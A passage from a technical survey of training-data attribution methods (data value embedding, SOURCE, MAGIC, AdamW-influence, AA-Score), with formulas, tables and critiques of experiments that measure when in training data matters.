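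Data value embedding, the method from Wang and colleagues, computes everything except the query's gradient. Each use of a training example gets a vector $e_s(z)$, and its score for a query is the dot product of this vector with the query's gradient on the finished model. A developer can therefore choose the queries afterwards. To avoid computing Hessians, they replace each one with a sum of outer products of the gradients in the batch, a form of the Gauss-Newton approximation. Writing $g_t(z)$ for the gradient of $z$ at step $t$ and $\mathcal{B}_t$ for the batch, the vectors then follow a backward recursion:

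$$e_s(z)=\eta_s g_s(z)-\eta_s\sum_{t=s+1}^{T-1}\sum_{z'\in\mathcal{B}_t}\big(g_t(z')^{\top}g_s(z)\big)\,e_t(z')$$

At the last step there is nothing to subtract, so the vector is the learning rate times the gradient. Later examples with similar gradients reduce an earlier example's influence. For example, a model with one parameter trains for two steps at a learning rate of 0.5, with one example per step. If the second example has gradient 1, its vector is 0.5. If the first has gradient 2, its vector starts at $0.5\times2=1$ and loses $0.5\times(1\times2)\times0.5=0.5$, so half remains. In a larger model, a second gradient at right angles to the first would subtract nothing.

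The replacement, a sum of outer products, can't have negative curvature, so the method misses cases in which downward curvature in the loss amplifies an early difference.

For larger models, the method also compresses the gradients by random projection and treats the layers as independent. It processed 668 examples per second for a 410-million-parameter model trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection, compared with 42 per second for LoGRA, an efficient implementation of influence functions. The method can also produce scores for intermediate checkpoints, which a benchmark needs if it takes readouts at the end of each window.

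Wang and colleagues checked the scores against retraining with a small network trained on MNIST handwritten digits for three epochs with plain SGD. They retrained it with one example left out of either the last epoch or all three. In both cases the scores correlated strongly with the measured effects. Influence functions correlated very weakly, and they gave the same scores in both cases because they ignore when an example was used. The last epoch is the easiest single epoch to test, because few steps follow it.

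### SOURCE

SOURCE needs only a handful of checkpoints. Bae and colleagues divide the run into segments and treat the gradients and the curvature within a segment as constant, using their averages over its checkpoints. A segment of $K$ steps then multiplies a difference by the same factor $K$ times, which is approximately

$$\bar{\mathbf{S}}=\exp(-\bar\eta K\bar{\mathbf{H}})$$

where the bars denote averages. Adding up the effects of an example's uses within the segment gives, apart from division by the number of examples,

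$$\bar{\mathbf{r}}=\big(\mathbf{I}-\exp(-\bar\eta K\bar{\mathbf{H}})\big)\bar{\mathbf{H}}^{-1}\bar{\mathbf{g}}$$

These are the two quantities in the two-stage formula given earlier.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, the second equation multiplies the gradient in a direction of curvature $\sigma$ by $(1-e^{-10\sigma})/\sigma$. For a steep direction with $\sigma=10$, this factor is 0.1, the same as the $1/\sigma$ an influence function uses. For a flat direction with $\sigma=0.001$, it is 9.95, while the influence function would give 1,000. An influence function assumes that training reached the minimum, but 100 steps cover only about 1% of the distance in this flat direction. SOURCE with a single segment is close to an influence function corrected for this incomplete training.

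SOURCE estimates the average over different data orders and doesn't use the step at which an example appeared, so it can't distinguish between times within a segment. In most experiments, Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints and three segments, which can support claims about the early, middle and late parts of a run but nothing finer. The calculation takes about six times as much compute as influence functions.

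Their tests on models trained in two stages used the rotated digits described earlier and PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. SOURCE applied to a single model usually had a higher LDS than the other methods averaged over ten models. On the rotated digits, they also retrained without the examples that each method ranked as most helpful to a test image. Removing the examples SOURCE ranked highest caused more misclassifications than removing those the other methods ranked highest. These results are good evidence that SOURCE can find the first-stage data that still matter after a second stage.

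HYDRA, an earlier method, simplifies the calculation by ignoring curvature. It treats every Hessian as zero, so in its estimates the effect of dropping a gradient persists unchanged to the end of training. In a comparison on images of clothing, Bae and colleagues found that a good approximation of the Hessian matters for accuracy.

### MAGIC and its sketched version

MAGIC computes the derivative exactly. Its algorithm, REPLAY, works backward from the end of training and recomputes the states it has not stored. At each step, it uses the derivative of the readout with respect to the current state to calculate how much each example in the batch contributed through that step. The state includes the optimizer's running averages, so MAGIC needs no separate formula for Adam. Summing an example's contributions over all steps gives its usual score for the whole run.

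Even an exact derivative gives only a linear prediction of the effect of removing data. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the data, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters. Its scores fell as the removals grew to 20%. The training must also be smooth, so that a slight change in an example's weight changes the derivative only slightly. Otherwise the derivative at full weight is a poor guide to what happens at zero weight. On long runs, the derivative that REPLAY carries backward can grow until it overflows, as it did when Lee and colleagues tried to cover a full run before turning to short windows.

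*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of backward calculations that MAGIC needs when there are many queries. The scores form a matrix with a row for each query and a column for each training example. Normally, each backward calculation produces one row. Because differentiation is linear, starting from a weighted sum of several queries' gradients produces the same weighted sum of their rows. The sketched method computes $B$ such sums and approximates every row by its projection onto them. To find the projections, it also differentiates forward through training once per weighted sum.

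The best mixtures depend on the purpose. One version, MAGE, tries to reproduce the matrix as closely as possible. Another, SPELL, gives every query equal weight, because the LDS ignores the size of each query's effects. Chen and colleagues tested both with 500 queries and 300 retrained models, each missing 1% of the training data:

| LDS for 500 queries | CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | TinyStories, GPT-2-style model |
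|---|---|---|
| SPELL, 50 calculations | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL, 100 calculations | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGE, 50 calculations | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| MAGIC, 500 calculations | 0.91 | 0.995 |

On CIFAR-10, MAGE's matrix had a relative error of 0.49 and SPELL's 0.84, yet SPELL had the higher LDS. A few queries with large effects account for most of the matrix error, but the LDS gives them no more weight than the others.

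For a benchmark of timing, running MAGIC exactly on 50 queries makes more sense than sketching 500, because the backward calculations take about as much compute and the scores are much more accurate. The sketch is useful when a developer needs some attribution for every query. Chen and colleagues tested only removals that lasted for the whole attributed run, so the accuracy of sketched scores for individual windows is unknown.

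### AdamW-influence

Data value embedding assumes plain SGD, but most language model developers train with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. The SGD formula can be wrong from the first step. At that step, Adam's two running averages contain only the current gradient $g$, so apart from weight decay and a tiny constant, the update is $\eta g/\sqrt{g^2}$. Its size is $\eta$, whatever the size of $g$. If one example supplies half of a gradient of 4, dropping it leaves 2, and the parameter moves by the same amount as before, whereas the SGD formula predicts a change of $2\eta$. Dropping the example affects later updates instead, because both averages now differ from those in the original run.

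Deng and colleagues derived AdamW-influence to follow these differences. Let $\dot\theta$, $\dot m$ and $\dot v$ be the derivatives with respect to $\varepsilon$ of the parameters, the average gradient and the average squared gradient. Dropping an example subtracts its gradient from the batch at step $s$, which changes both averages. At every later step,

$$\dot m_k=\beta_1\dot m_{k-1}+(1-\beta_1)\mathbf{H}_k\dot\theta_k$$

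$$\dot v_k=\beta_2\dot v_{k-1}+2(1-\beta_2)\,g_k\odot\mathbf{H}_k\dot\theta_k$$

$$\dot\theta_{k+1}=(1-\eta_k\lambda)\dot\theta_k-\eta_k(\mathbf{D}_k\dot m_k-\mathbf{S}_k\dot v_k)$$

Here $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the decay rates of the averages, $\lambda$ is the weight decay, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The diagonal matrices $\mathbf{D}_k$ and $\mathbf{S}_k$ describe how sensitive the update is to each average. Without the averages and the weight decay, the equations reduce to the SGD formula.

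Like data value embedding, AdamW-influence works backward through the run and replaces the Hessian with outer products of gradients. It needs about three times as much memory and computation because it tracks three quantities instead of one. Random projection would not preserve Adam's separate scaling of each parameter, so Deng and colleagues computed scores on random subsets of the parameters for all but the smallest network. For the language models, they averaged the scores from ten subsets.

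### The test against single-step retraining

To test AdamW-influence, Deng and colleagues dropped single examples from single steps and trained to the end again. They did this in four settings, all with AdamW:

- a small fully connected network (MLP) on 4,992 MNIST digits, for one epoch
- a convolutional network (CNN) on the same number of digits, for one epoch
- GPT-2 on 512 blocks of WikiText-2, each 128 tokens long, for three epochs
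- Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on 512 instructions from the Alpaca dataset, for one epoch

They retrained for 200 random examples in each MNIST setting and 50 in each language setting. For each query, they computed the Spearman correlation between the predicted and measured effects across these examples, then averaged the correlations over hundreds of queries. The SGD formula in the comparison is their implementation of data value embedding.

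| Setting | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| MNIST, CNN | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | 0.00005 | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Alpaca, Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
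| | 0.000002 | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

AdamW-influence did better in every row, but the relative gains are a poor guide to how useful the improvement is. The largest gain is sixfold, from 0.015 to 0.090, and both scores are too low to help anyone choose data. The gain on GPT-2 is more useful because it turns a weak predictor into a fairly good one.

When the researchers trained the MNIST networks with SGD instead, the ranking reversed. At a learning rate of 0.001, the SGD formula scored 0.707 on the MLP and 0.808 on the CNN, while AdamW-influence scored 0.047 and 0.036. AdamW-influence is therefore not better in general, and an evaluator should match the formula to the optimizer before judging how well a method accounts for timing.

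Even the good scores come from easy cases. The best score on the MLP was 0.948, at a learning rate of 0.000001. At 0.001, a common learning rate for Adam on small networks, the score was 0.205. With the stated batch sizes, the runs in the table last between 48 and 78 steps. Adam usually moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate in one step, so over a whole run at 0.000001 a parameter would move by less than about 0.0001. A network that has barely changed is easy to describe with a linear formula, but there is also very little learning to attribute.

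### Where the error comes from

Deng and colleagues sort the errors into three kinds. Configuration errors arise when the formula describes a training procedure that differs from the real one, for instance in its optimizer, batches or learning-rate schedule. Algorithm errors come from the approximations that make the calculation feasible. System errors are the small differences between replays described earlier.

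They split the SGD formula's error on the MLP into the part that AdamW-influence removes, the part due to AdamW-influence's own error in the parameters, and a residual. The residual was small throughout, so once they had corrected the optimizer, nearly all the remaining error was in the estimated change to the parameters. The share due to the wrong optimizer was largest at low learning rates and near the end of the run, because the linear approximation is already good there and the choice of optimizer makes up more of the remaining error.

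They attribute the remaining error mainly to the linear approximation, as in the one-parameter example. At each step, the formula uses the curvature at the original run's parameters, but the changed run has different parameters. A higher learning rate makes the error at each step larger, and a longer horizon gives errors more steps to accumulate. On both MNIST networks, the error in the parameters rose with the learning rate and fell as the dropped step moved closer to the end of training.

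Their results for longer GPT-2 runs show that a long horizon reduces accuracy much less when each step is small. With blocks of 256 tokens, doubling the number of blocks from 512 to 1,024 lengthens training from 48 to 96 steps. This lowered the correlation for AdamW-influence from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of 0.0001, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at 0.00001.

However, linearization may not be the only cause. AdamW-influence also replaces the true Hessian with outer products of gradients, which contributes to the measured error in the parameters. The formula multiplies the Hessian by the learning rate at each step, so a wrong Hessian would also cause larger errors at high learning rates and over long horizons. The experiments cannot separate the two causes. MAGIC's high scores suggest that an exact derivative can do considerably better, at least when training is smooth. Running MAGIC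 on the same single-step removals would show how much of the error is due to the approximate Hessian. If MAGIC failed at the same learning rates, the problem would be linear prediction itself, which a better Hessian approximation would not fix.

Lowering the learning rate doesn't remove all of the error. With AdamW, the CNN's correlation stopped improving at about 0.79. With SGD, the matching formula scored only 0.616 at the lowest rate tried, down from 0.808 at a rate of 0.001. Gradient compression may be responsible, since it discards information at any learning rate.

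### Estimating the error without retraining

An evaluator who has no budget for retraining might still want to know which scores to distrust. Deng and colleagues derived a proxy for this from the first term that the linear approximation leaves out. For parameter $i$ at step $t$, the size of the new error is roughly

$$|r_{t,i}|\sim\eta_t\left(\frac{\|\dot\theta_t\|^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}}+\frac{[\mathbf{H}_t\dot\theta_t]_i^2}{\hat v_{t,i}}\right)$$

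where $\hat v_{t,i}$ is Adam's corrected average of the squared gradient. The first term reflects the changing curvature of the loss. The second comes from Adam's division by the running gradient size and has no counterpart in SGD. Both depend on the square of the estimated difference $\dot\theta_t$, so an example that displaces the parameters twice as far has about four times the error per step.

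The full derivation carries these errors forward through later steps, as the main formula does with the dropped gradient. In practice, the researchers added them up along the run, which is reasonable when each step changes an existing error only slightly. The proxy reuses quantities that AdamW-influence already calculates and needs one extra Hessian-vector product per step.

To validate the proxy, they retrained without each of the 4,992 training examples in turn, for both MNIST networks at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.0001. The Spearman correlation between the proxy and the true size of the error in the parameters was between 0.83 and 0.89. Part of this strong agreement probably reflects timing. Error has more time to accumulate for examples from early steps, so even a proxy that only counted the remaining steps might do fairly well. A correlation among examples from the same step would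 show how well the proxy identifies those with unreliable estimates.

The proxy also measures error in the parameters, not in the query's loss. A large parameter error is harmless if it lies in directions that do not affect the query, and the proxy does not show whether a score should be raised or lowered. It is useful for flagging windows whose scores need checking, but it cannot replace the check.

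The same trade-off applies when developers use the scores to choose training data. Deng and colleagues picked examples during training according to how much each should reduce the validation loss $K$ steps later. A larger $K$ captures more of an example's effect but also adds more error. On the MNIST MLP, the best of the four horizons they tried was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. They also fine-tuned Llama on half of the candidate examples from Tulu 3, an instruction dataset. Choosing examples with AdamW-influence two steps ahead gave a test perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.89, compared with 1.96 for scoring the data over a complete earlier run and then retraining, and 2.03 for using the SGD formula during training. Lower perplexity is better. An estimator can therefore be useful for selecting data even if its scores for the final model are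 poor.

### Is data more influential early and late in training?

The best-known claim about timing from these methods concerns pretraining. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M on 1% of the Pile, scored the training examples with data value embedding, and averaged the scores in each batch. A batch's average influence on the final model was very high for a brief period at the start, low for a long time after that, and then rose gradually until the end.

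They attribute the early peak to the large gradients at the start of training. Gradients shrink quickly afterwards, so later steps erase relatively little of the early effect. Examples from the middle of the run have smaller gradients, and similar examples later in the run reduce their influence further. Examples near the end have the fewest later examples to reduce their influence.

One test of the method used GPT-2, trained for three epochs on WikiText-103. The query was an exact copy of a training text about a military video game. That text scored highest of all the training data at the checkpoints after the second and third epochs. After the first epoch, a text about the history of war ranked higher, because the model had trained on the video game text during the low-influence stretch.

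All of these are estimated scores. The researchers checked the method by retraining a small network on MNIST with plain SGD. For language models they used the SGD formula in place of one for Adam, which roughly halved the correlation with measured effects in the later tests on GPT-2. The early peak is also where the horizon is longest and the formula least reliable. They also divided each batch's score by its learning rate, which is a factor in the formula, so the curve shows influence per unit of learning rate. Dropping a batch during warmup, when the learning rate is still low, would therefore have a smaller effect relative to the rest of the run than the curve suggests.

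The experiment mentioned earlier, in which selecting data at the two ends of training was nearly enough, directly measured the benefit of selecting better data at different times. Batches were selected if their gradients were similar to those of validation data, up to step 2,000 and again after step 20,000. Selecting only in the initial period, less than 4% of training, gave about half of the gain. The experiment supports the practical advice to concentrate selection at the two ends. But selection replaces data with better data, so it measures a different effect from dropping a batch, and the middle of training might matter a great deal for reasons unrelated to how well this selection rule works.

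A direct test would drop comparable batches from the beginning, middle and end of a smaller run and compare the final losses. It would also need the control for early sensitivity described above.

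## Published tests on windows and stages of training

In 2026, two groups tested attribution over stretches of training longer than a single step. Lee and colleagues removed text from short windows while small language models were learning arithmetic, and Zhang and colleagues skipped whole stages of training. Both report correlations above 0.9 between predicted and measured effects, but they correlated different quantities, so the figures support different claims.

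### A skill that arrives at a known time

For *MathaMAGICal*, Lee and colleagues trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch, half on filtered web text and half on synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic comes from short programs, such as starting with 17, multiplying by 2 and adding 6. The researchers wrote these in four formats, which they call families:

- worked examples, which state a problem and then give each intermediate result
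- primitive facts, single calculations such as 412 + 6 = 418 that never feed into one another
- verbal procedures, which describe the same steps in ordinary sentences
- code traces, which write them as assignments to a variable

Each family supplies an eighth of the training tokens, and the researchers matched how often each program recurs so that no family benefits from more repetition. All 200 test problems require a model to combine familiar operations in an order it has not seen in training, adding first and then multiplying. Models trained without arithmetic solved none of the problems.

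The main model has 152 million parameters and trained on 3.0 billion tokens in 91,553 steps. It solved all 200 problems by about a third of the way through training.

### Four windows of 100 steps

Lee and colleagues tested this model with the window removal described earlier, in which 100-step branches make two passes over 25,600 new blocks of text, with and without a random 1% of the blocks. They placed the four windows by accuracy, at checkpoints where the model solved 0, 17, 89 and 174 problems. They ran MAGIC backward through each window to give every 512-token block a score for each of eight queries. They measured the loss on the answers to held-out problems and computed each LDS from 48 removals.

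| Window | First step | Solved at start | Median LDS (range over queries) | Loss with nothing removed | Spread of loss changes | Spread relative to loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 1,510 | 0 | 0.991 (0.980–0.995) | 0.342 | 0.000266 | 0.08% |
| Skill appearing | 2,114 | 17 | 0.863 (0.777–0.960) | 0.101 | 0.000227 | 0.22% |
| Skill forming | 2,718 | 89 | 0.992 (0.983–0.996) | 0.0067 | 0.0000767 | 1.14% |
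| Skill present | 4,530 | 174 | 0.991 (0.985–0.994) | 0.00055 | 0.00000609 | 1.11% |

The spread is the standard deviation across the 48 removals. Correlations over 48 subsets vary by only about 0.15 by chance, so MAGIC clearly predicted the removals in all four windows. It did worst when the model had just begun to solve problems, which would fit Heidari and colleagues' finding that groups of data interact most while a skill is emerging. The 86M model does not show this pattern. In windows with a smaller batch, the LDS was 0.61 before the skill emerged, 0.90 while it was forming and 0.93 once it was present.

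All four checkpoints come from the first 5% of the run, when the model learned most of the skill.

The last two columns of the table lead to opposite conclusions about when the data mattered most. The effect of removing 1% of the blocks fell 44-fold from the first window to the last, but the loss fell about 600-fold, so the effect grew about 14-fold relative to the loss. The data therefore mattered most before the skill appeared if the effect is measured in loss, but from the third window on if it is measured in the logarithm of the loss. A benchmark that compares windows has to fix this scale in advance, because choosing it afterwards could reverse the result.

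Lee and colleagues also tested a much simpler estimator, gradient-dot, on the same removals. It multiplies a block's gradient by the query's gradient at the window's first checkpoint and does not account for later training. Its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.10 on four 86M windows, and 0.21 and 0.13 on two 152M windows. MAGIC scored between 0.57 and 0.99 on the same six windows. Retraining was needed to show that gradient-dot predicted poorly, because its ratings of arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful seemed plausible for a model learning arithmetic.

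This is a weak baseline, though. The researchers had planned to include SOURCE and TrackStar, but SOURCE exceeded a 24-hour limit on its first segment, and they set up TrackStar incorrectly and did not rerun it. The comparison therefore shows that following training through the window helps a lot, but not whether exact differentiation is necessary or a few averaged checkpoints would be enough.

### Longer windows and the full run

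The 86M experiments varied the length of the window and the batch size:

| Steps | Blocks per step | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 512 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 100 | 128 | 0.854 |
| 100 | 256 | 0.57–0.94 |
| 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 256 | −0.08 |

Another window, with 64 blocks per step, had an LDS of 0.08. Lee and colleagues warn that steps and batch size are confounded, because a smaller batch needs more steps to cover the same data. If the 64-block window used as much data as the 128-block one, it lasted 200 steps, so its low score could be due to either the number of steps or the batch size. They did not run the 86M window that would help most to separate the two, with 100 steps of 512 blocks.

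The confounding matters less for the main conclusion. The last three rows have the same batch size, and the LDS still falls from at least 0.57 to about zero as the window grows from 100 steps to 400. At 100 steps, halving the batch from 256 to 128 did not push the LDS below the range for 256. Window length therefore looks like the more important factor, which agrees with what Deng and colleagues found for single steps. But at a fixed batch size, a longer window also trains on more blocks or repeats them more often, so those rows differ in more than length.

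Over the full 86M run of 30,518 steps, MAGIC failed to produce a finite score for 44.7% of the blocks. The derivative that it carries backward grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. At that rate, a derivative that starts near 1 exceeds the 32-bit limit of around $3.4\times10^{38}$ after 18,000 to 22,000 steps, which roughly accounts for the share of blocks without scores. These blocks are from the beginning of training because the calculation starts at the end.

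The finite scores were not credible either. The largest was $5.5\times10^{30}$, and no block of text can change a loss by that much. At this growth rate, scores double with about every 150 steps further back in training, so the predicted effect of removing a random set of blocks would depend almost entirely on the earliest few blocks in the set.

The researchers then limited the size of the derivative during the backward calculation, which leaves the trained model unchanged. This made every score finite, but the LDS was 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another. With 12 subsets per seed, the 95% confidence interval around 0.217 runs from about −0.41 to 0.70, which excludes the accuracy of the best short windows but not that of a moderately good estimator. The small-sample bias that Vary and colleagues describe is too small to explain the low scores. By their formula, using 12 subsets would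 lower a true correlation of 0.5 only to about 0.46 on average.

It also does not test MAGIC as designed, because cutting down the derivative during the calculation means the result is no longer the true derivative. The alternative was to make training smoother by adding a larger constant under the square root in Adam's update, but the models trained that way learned no arithmetic.

The result also doesn't mean that attribution fails on every complete run. In the GPT-2 comparison by Quirke and colleagues, MAGIC scored 0.983 on a whole fine-tuning run, though fine-tuning is much shorter and starts from a trained model. The 86M run starts from random parameters, so a fair test of it would also need the control for early sensitivity described earlier.

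### What happens after the window

The 152M windows are branches off the main run. They were trained on fresh data, with a batch eight times as large and a constant learning rate nearly a third lower than the main run's at the same checkpoints. Larger batches and smaller steps both make training smoother, so the branches were probably easier to predict than the main run.

Between the second and third checkpoints, the main run went from 17 solved problems to 89, making 604 updates over about 39,000 blocks. A branch from the second checkpoint processed more blocks (51,200, counting both passes), but its accuracy changed by at most seven problems within any window, probably because it made only 100 updates.

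A readout at the end of a short window can also record an effect that later disappears. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured this by training 32 GPT-2 models from scratch, with eight seeds in each of four conditions. In three conditions, they replaced one of the 256 sequences in the batch at step 200 of 9,536 with a sequence containing a 194-token passage, using a different passage for each condition. In the fourth, they left the batch unchanged. Models with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical up to that step.

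Two of the passages were fluent prose. Fifty steps after seeing one of them, models predicted it better than models that had seen something else in its place. The difference in loss was 0.039 for the first passage and 0.044 for the second, with the same sign in all eight seeds. By the end of training, the differences were 0.010 and −0.009, neither distinguishable from zero. For the first passage, the experiment could have detected a final difference of 0.025, so the effect had clearly shrunk. For the second, the smallest detectable difference was 0.079, larger than the original effect, so it is less certain that the effect faded.

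The models that had seen a passage finished training with parameters well away from those of their unmodified counterparts, at up to 44% of the distance between models trained from two different seeds, yet they performed almost identically on other text. An estimator could therefore be right about how far an example moved the parameters and still mislead someone who wants to know how much the example affected the finished model's behaviour.

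Stopping at the end of each window saved a great deal of training. Each repetition of a window processed about 26 million tokens, so the 192 repetitions processed 5.0 billion, equivalent to the 1.7 main runs mentioned earlier. Because all four windows are near the beginning of training, continuing every repetition to the end of the original schedule would have taken the equivalent of about 186 main runs. Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much compute as the training it attributes, so eight queries in each of the four windows would add the equivalent of 0.8 to 1.4 main runs to the 1.7.

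### Individual blocks and whole families

The scores for individual blocks did not carry over from one run to another, and they did not agree well between queries within a run. In one window, the block rankings for the eight queries correlated with each other at between 0.08 and 0.42, although all eight tested the same arithmetic skill. Removing the blocks that scored as harmful for one query would therefore give little assurance of improving results on the other seven.

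Families were more consistent. Lee and colleagues took the 5% of blocks with the most helpful scores and divided each family's share of these by its share of the whole window. They call this ratio the lift, and chance would give a lift of 1. When the skill was appearing, worked examples made up 12.5% of the blocks but 33% of the most helpful ones, a lift of 2.64.

The deletion experiment described earlier covered every family, with three seeds for each family and three for random removal. It started from the checkpoint where the skill was appearing. Removing 3,200 blocks eliminated an entire arithmetic family but only a quarter of the web text.

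| Family | Lift before the skill | Lift as it appears | Lift as it forms | Lift once present | Problems solved after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.83 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.44 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.13 | 2.14 | 2.40 | 1.63 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.20 | 1.39 | 1.51 | 0.98 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 0.96 | 1.21 | 1.15 | 0.89 | 143.7 |
| Web text | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 163 |
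| Random blocks | | | | | 148 |

The families that were overrepresented among the most helpful blocks were overrepresented among the most harmful ones by nearly the same factor. In the first window, worked examples had a lift of 2.83 at the helpful end and 2.63 at the harmful end. Lift therefore measures how strongly a family's blocks raise or lower the loss, not whether the family is helpful overall.

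Even so, ranking the four arithmetic families by how much their deletion hurt accuracy gave the same order as ranking them by lift at that checkpoint. Four items have 24 possible orders, so this would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The two rankings also matched for the 86M model, with worked examples and primitive facts again at the top, which makes coincidence less likely. But the lower half of the order is uncertain, because neither deleting code traces nor deleting verbal procedures differed significantly from random removal at 152M. Worked examples may also rank high because they are the only family in the format of the test. Without them, the models may not have learned how to answer, whatever arithmetic they knew.

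The lifts also suggest that each family's influence depends on timing, since worked examples stand out most before the skill appears and primitive facts while it is forming. Nobody has tested this by retraining, because every deletion at 152M started from the same checkpoint. The high LDS in each window does not test it either, because it measures how well random sets of blocks are ranked within one window. A direct test would delete each family from each of the four windows and train all the branches to a common end point. This test might need fewer repetitions, because deleting whole families has much larger effects than removing 1% of the blocks at random.

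In another experiment, Lee and colleagues pretrained one 86M model on code and another on web text, then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The model pretrained on code went on to solve 130 problems, and the other solved 26. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.995 or higher in a window from each arithmetic phase, and worked examples were overrepresented in both by similar factors. The gap of 104 problems came from pretraining, which the windows did not cover, so no score for the arithmetic data could explain it. An evaluator has to change an earlier stage to measure its contribution.

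### Scoring a stage as a sum of steps

Zhang and colleagues did this by skipping stages entirely. Their estimator, the AA-Score (for "accountability attribution"), follows the optimizer's whole state $\xi_k=(\theta_k,v_k)$, the parameters together with the velocity. Skipping step $t$ initially changes the state by the update that the step would have made, $\xi_{t+1}-\xi_t$. Each later step multiplies this difference by a matrix

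$$\mathbf{M}_k=\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{I}-\eta_k(\mathbf{H}_k+\lambda\mathbf{I}) & -\eta_k\mu\mathbf{I}\\ \mathbf{H}_k+\lambda\mathbf{I} & \mu\mathbf{I}\end{pmatrix}$$

where $\mu$ is the momentum factor and $\lambda$ the weight decay. The score for a stage $S$ adds up the results for its steps:

$$\hat\tau_S=\nabla\gamma(x,\theta_K)^{\top}\sum_{t\in S}\big[\mathbf{M}_{K-1}\cdots\mathbf{M}_{t+1}(\xi_{t+1}-\xi_t)\big]_{\theta}$$

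Here $\gamma$ is the readout on test point $x$, usually the log-likelihood of the correct answer. $K$ is the end of training, and the subscript $\theta$ means that only the parameters are kept. A positive score means that the stage helped. As with data value embedding, everything except the query's gradient has to be computed only once.

Adding up the effects of individual steps causes an error unrelated to curvature. In the invented one-parameter model from earlier, step 1 raised the prediction by 3, and the three later steps cut this to 0.375. Step 2 lowered the prediction by 0.5, and the two later steps cut this to −0.125. The sum is 0.25. But skipping both steps lowers the final prediction from 4 to 3.375, so their joint effect is 0.625. The sum is too small because it includes step 2's shrinking of step 1's effect, which doesn't happen in a run that skips both. The correct calculation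 adds the two updates first and then applies only the steps after the stage: $(3-0.5)/4=0.625$.

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the estimator's error:

$$\text{error}\le\tfrac12\,L_\gamma\big(D_S\,e^{\eta\Lambda h}\big)^2$$

Here $h$ is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training, $D_S$ is the total length of the skipped updates, $\eta$ is the largest learning rate, and $\Lambda$ limits how fast later steps can amplify a difference. $L_\gamma$ depends on how quickly the curvature of the loss and the slope of the readout change, and grows with $h$. The proof uses the correct calculation for a stage, not the sum. In the invented model, the curvature and slope are constant, so the bound is zero, but the sum is wrong by 0.375. The bound therefore does not cover the AA-Score as the paper defines it, except for single-step stages or those so short and gentle that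 the two formulas nearly agree.

The bound is also very loose. If $\eta\Lambda$ is 0.01 and $h$ is 1,000, the square of the exponential factor is about 500 million. The bound is useful mainly as a qualitative warning that early stages and stages with large updates are the hardest to score.

### Skipping a stage and retraining

Zhang and colleagues measured the true effect of a stage by skipping it. They started from the checkpoint just before that stage and continued with the one after it, using the original data and settings. They restarted the learning-rate schedule and set the velocity to zero, as a developer would when launching each stage as a separate job.

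This differs slightly from what the AA-Score estimates, because its formula carries the velocity across the stage boundary. If the original pipeline also restarted the optimizer at each stage, the comparison between the two runs is fair, but the estimator should have discarded the difference in velocity at the boundary. If the original pipeline did not restart it, the measured effect includes the effect of the restart. As described earlier, leftover velocity can have the effect of up to nine extra steps, which is large when two of the experiment's three stages lasted 20 steps.

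For two tests on MNIST, the researchers instead skipped particular updates inside a run. In one, they inserted a single image of a 4 into training data that otherwise contained none. In the other, they gave wrong labels to five consecutive batches. The estimates had correlations of 0.944 and 0.949 with the measured effects. The remaining tests used pipelines with three stages:

| Pipeline | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
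|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, upright, then rotated by 45° and 90° | 0.952 | 0.935 | 0.948 |
| CelebA, recognizing blonde hair in photographs | 0.552 | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| CivilComments, detecting toxic comments | 0.858 | 0.979 | 0.975 |
| Chest X-rays from the US, Spain and Vietnam | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.741 |

The average correlation over the five MNIST tests is 0.946. In 15 further tests with stages of 20 steps, on image classifiers and on language models of up to 410 million parameters, the correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.99.

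The last column is a much easier test than the others. Skipping the final stage leaves the model as it was at the end of stage 2, so the ground truth is a stored checkpoint that requires no retraining, and an estimator does not have to follow the effect through later data. The rise from 0.552 to 0.844 on CelebA as less training remains fits this, but the X-ray result has its lowest correlation for the last stage. The only possible errors there come from adding up steps within the stage, approximating the curvature and treating the readout as linear. The X-ray models' learning rate of 0.01, the highest in any of these experiments, would make all three errors larger.

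These correlations test only whether the estimator can identify which test points depend most on a stage. It may be able to do this largely from the labels. Suppose that skipping a stage makes a classifier more likely to answer "blonde". The log-likelihood then rises for the blonde half of the test images and falls for the other half. If the two halves change by +1 and −1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each half, an estimator that used only the label and the direction of the shift would have a correlation of 0.96. It is unknown whether anything like this happened in these experiments, but a baseline that predicts from the label alone would show how much of each correlation the label could explain.

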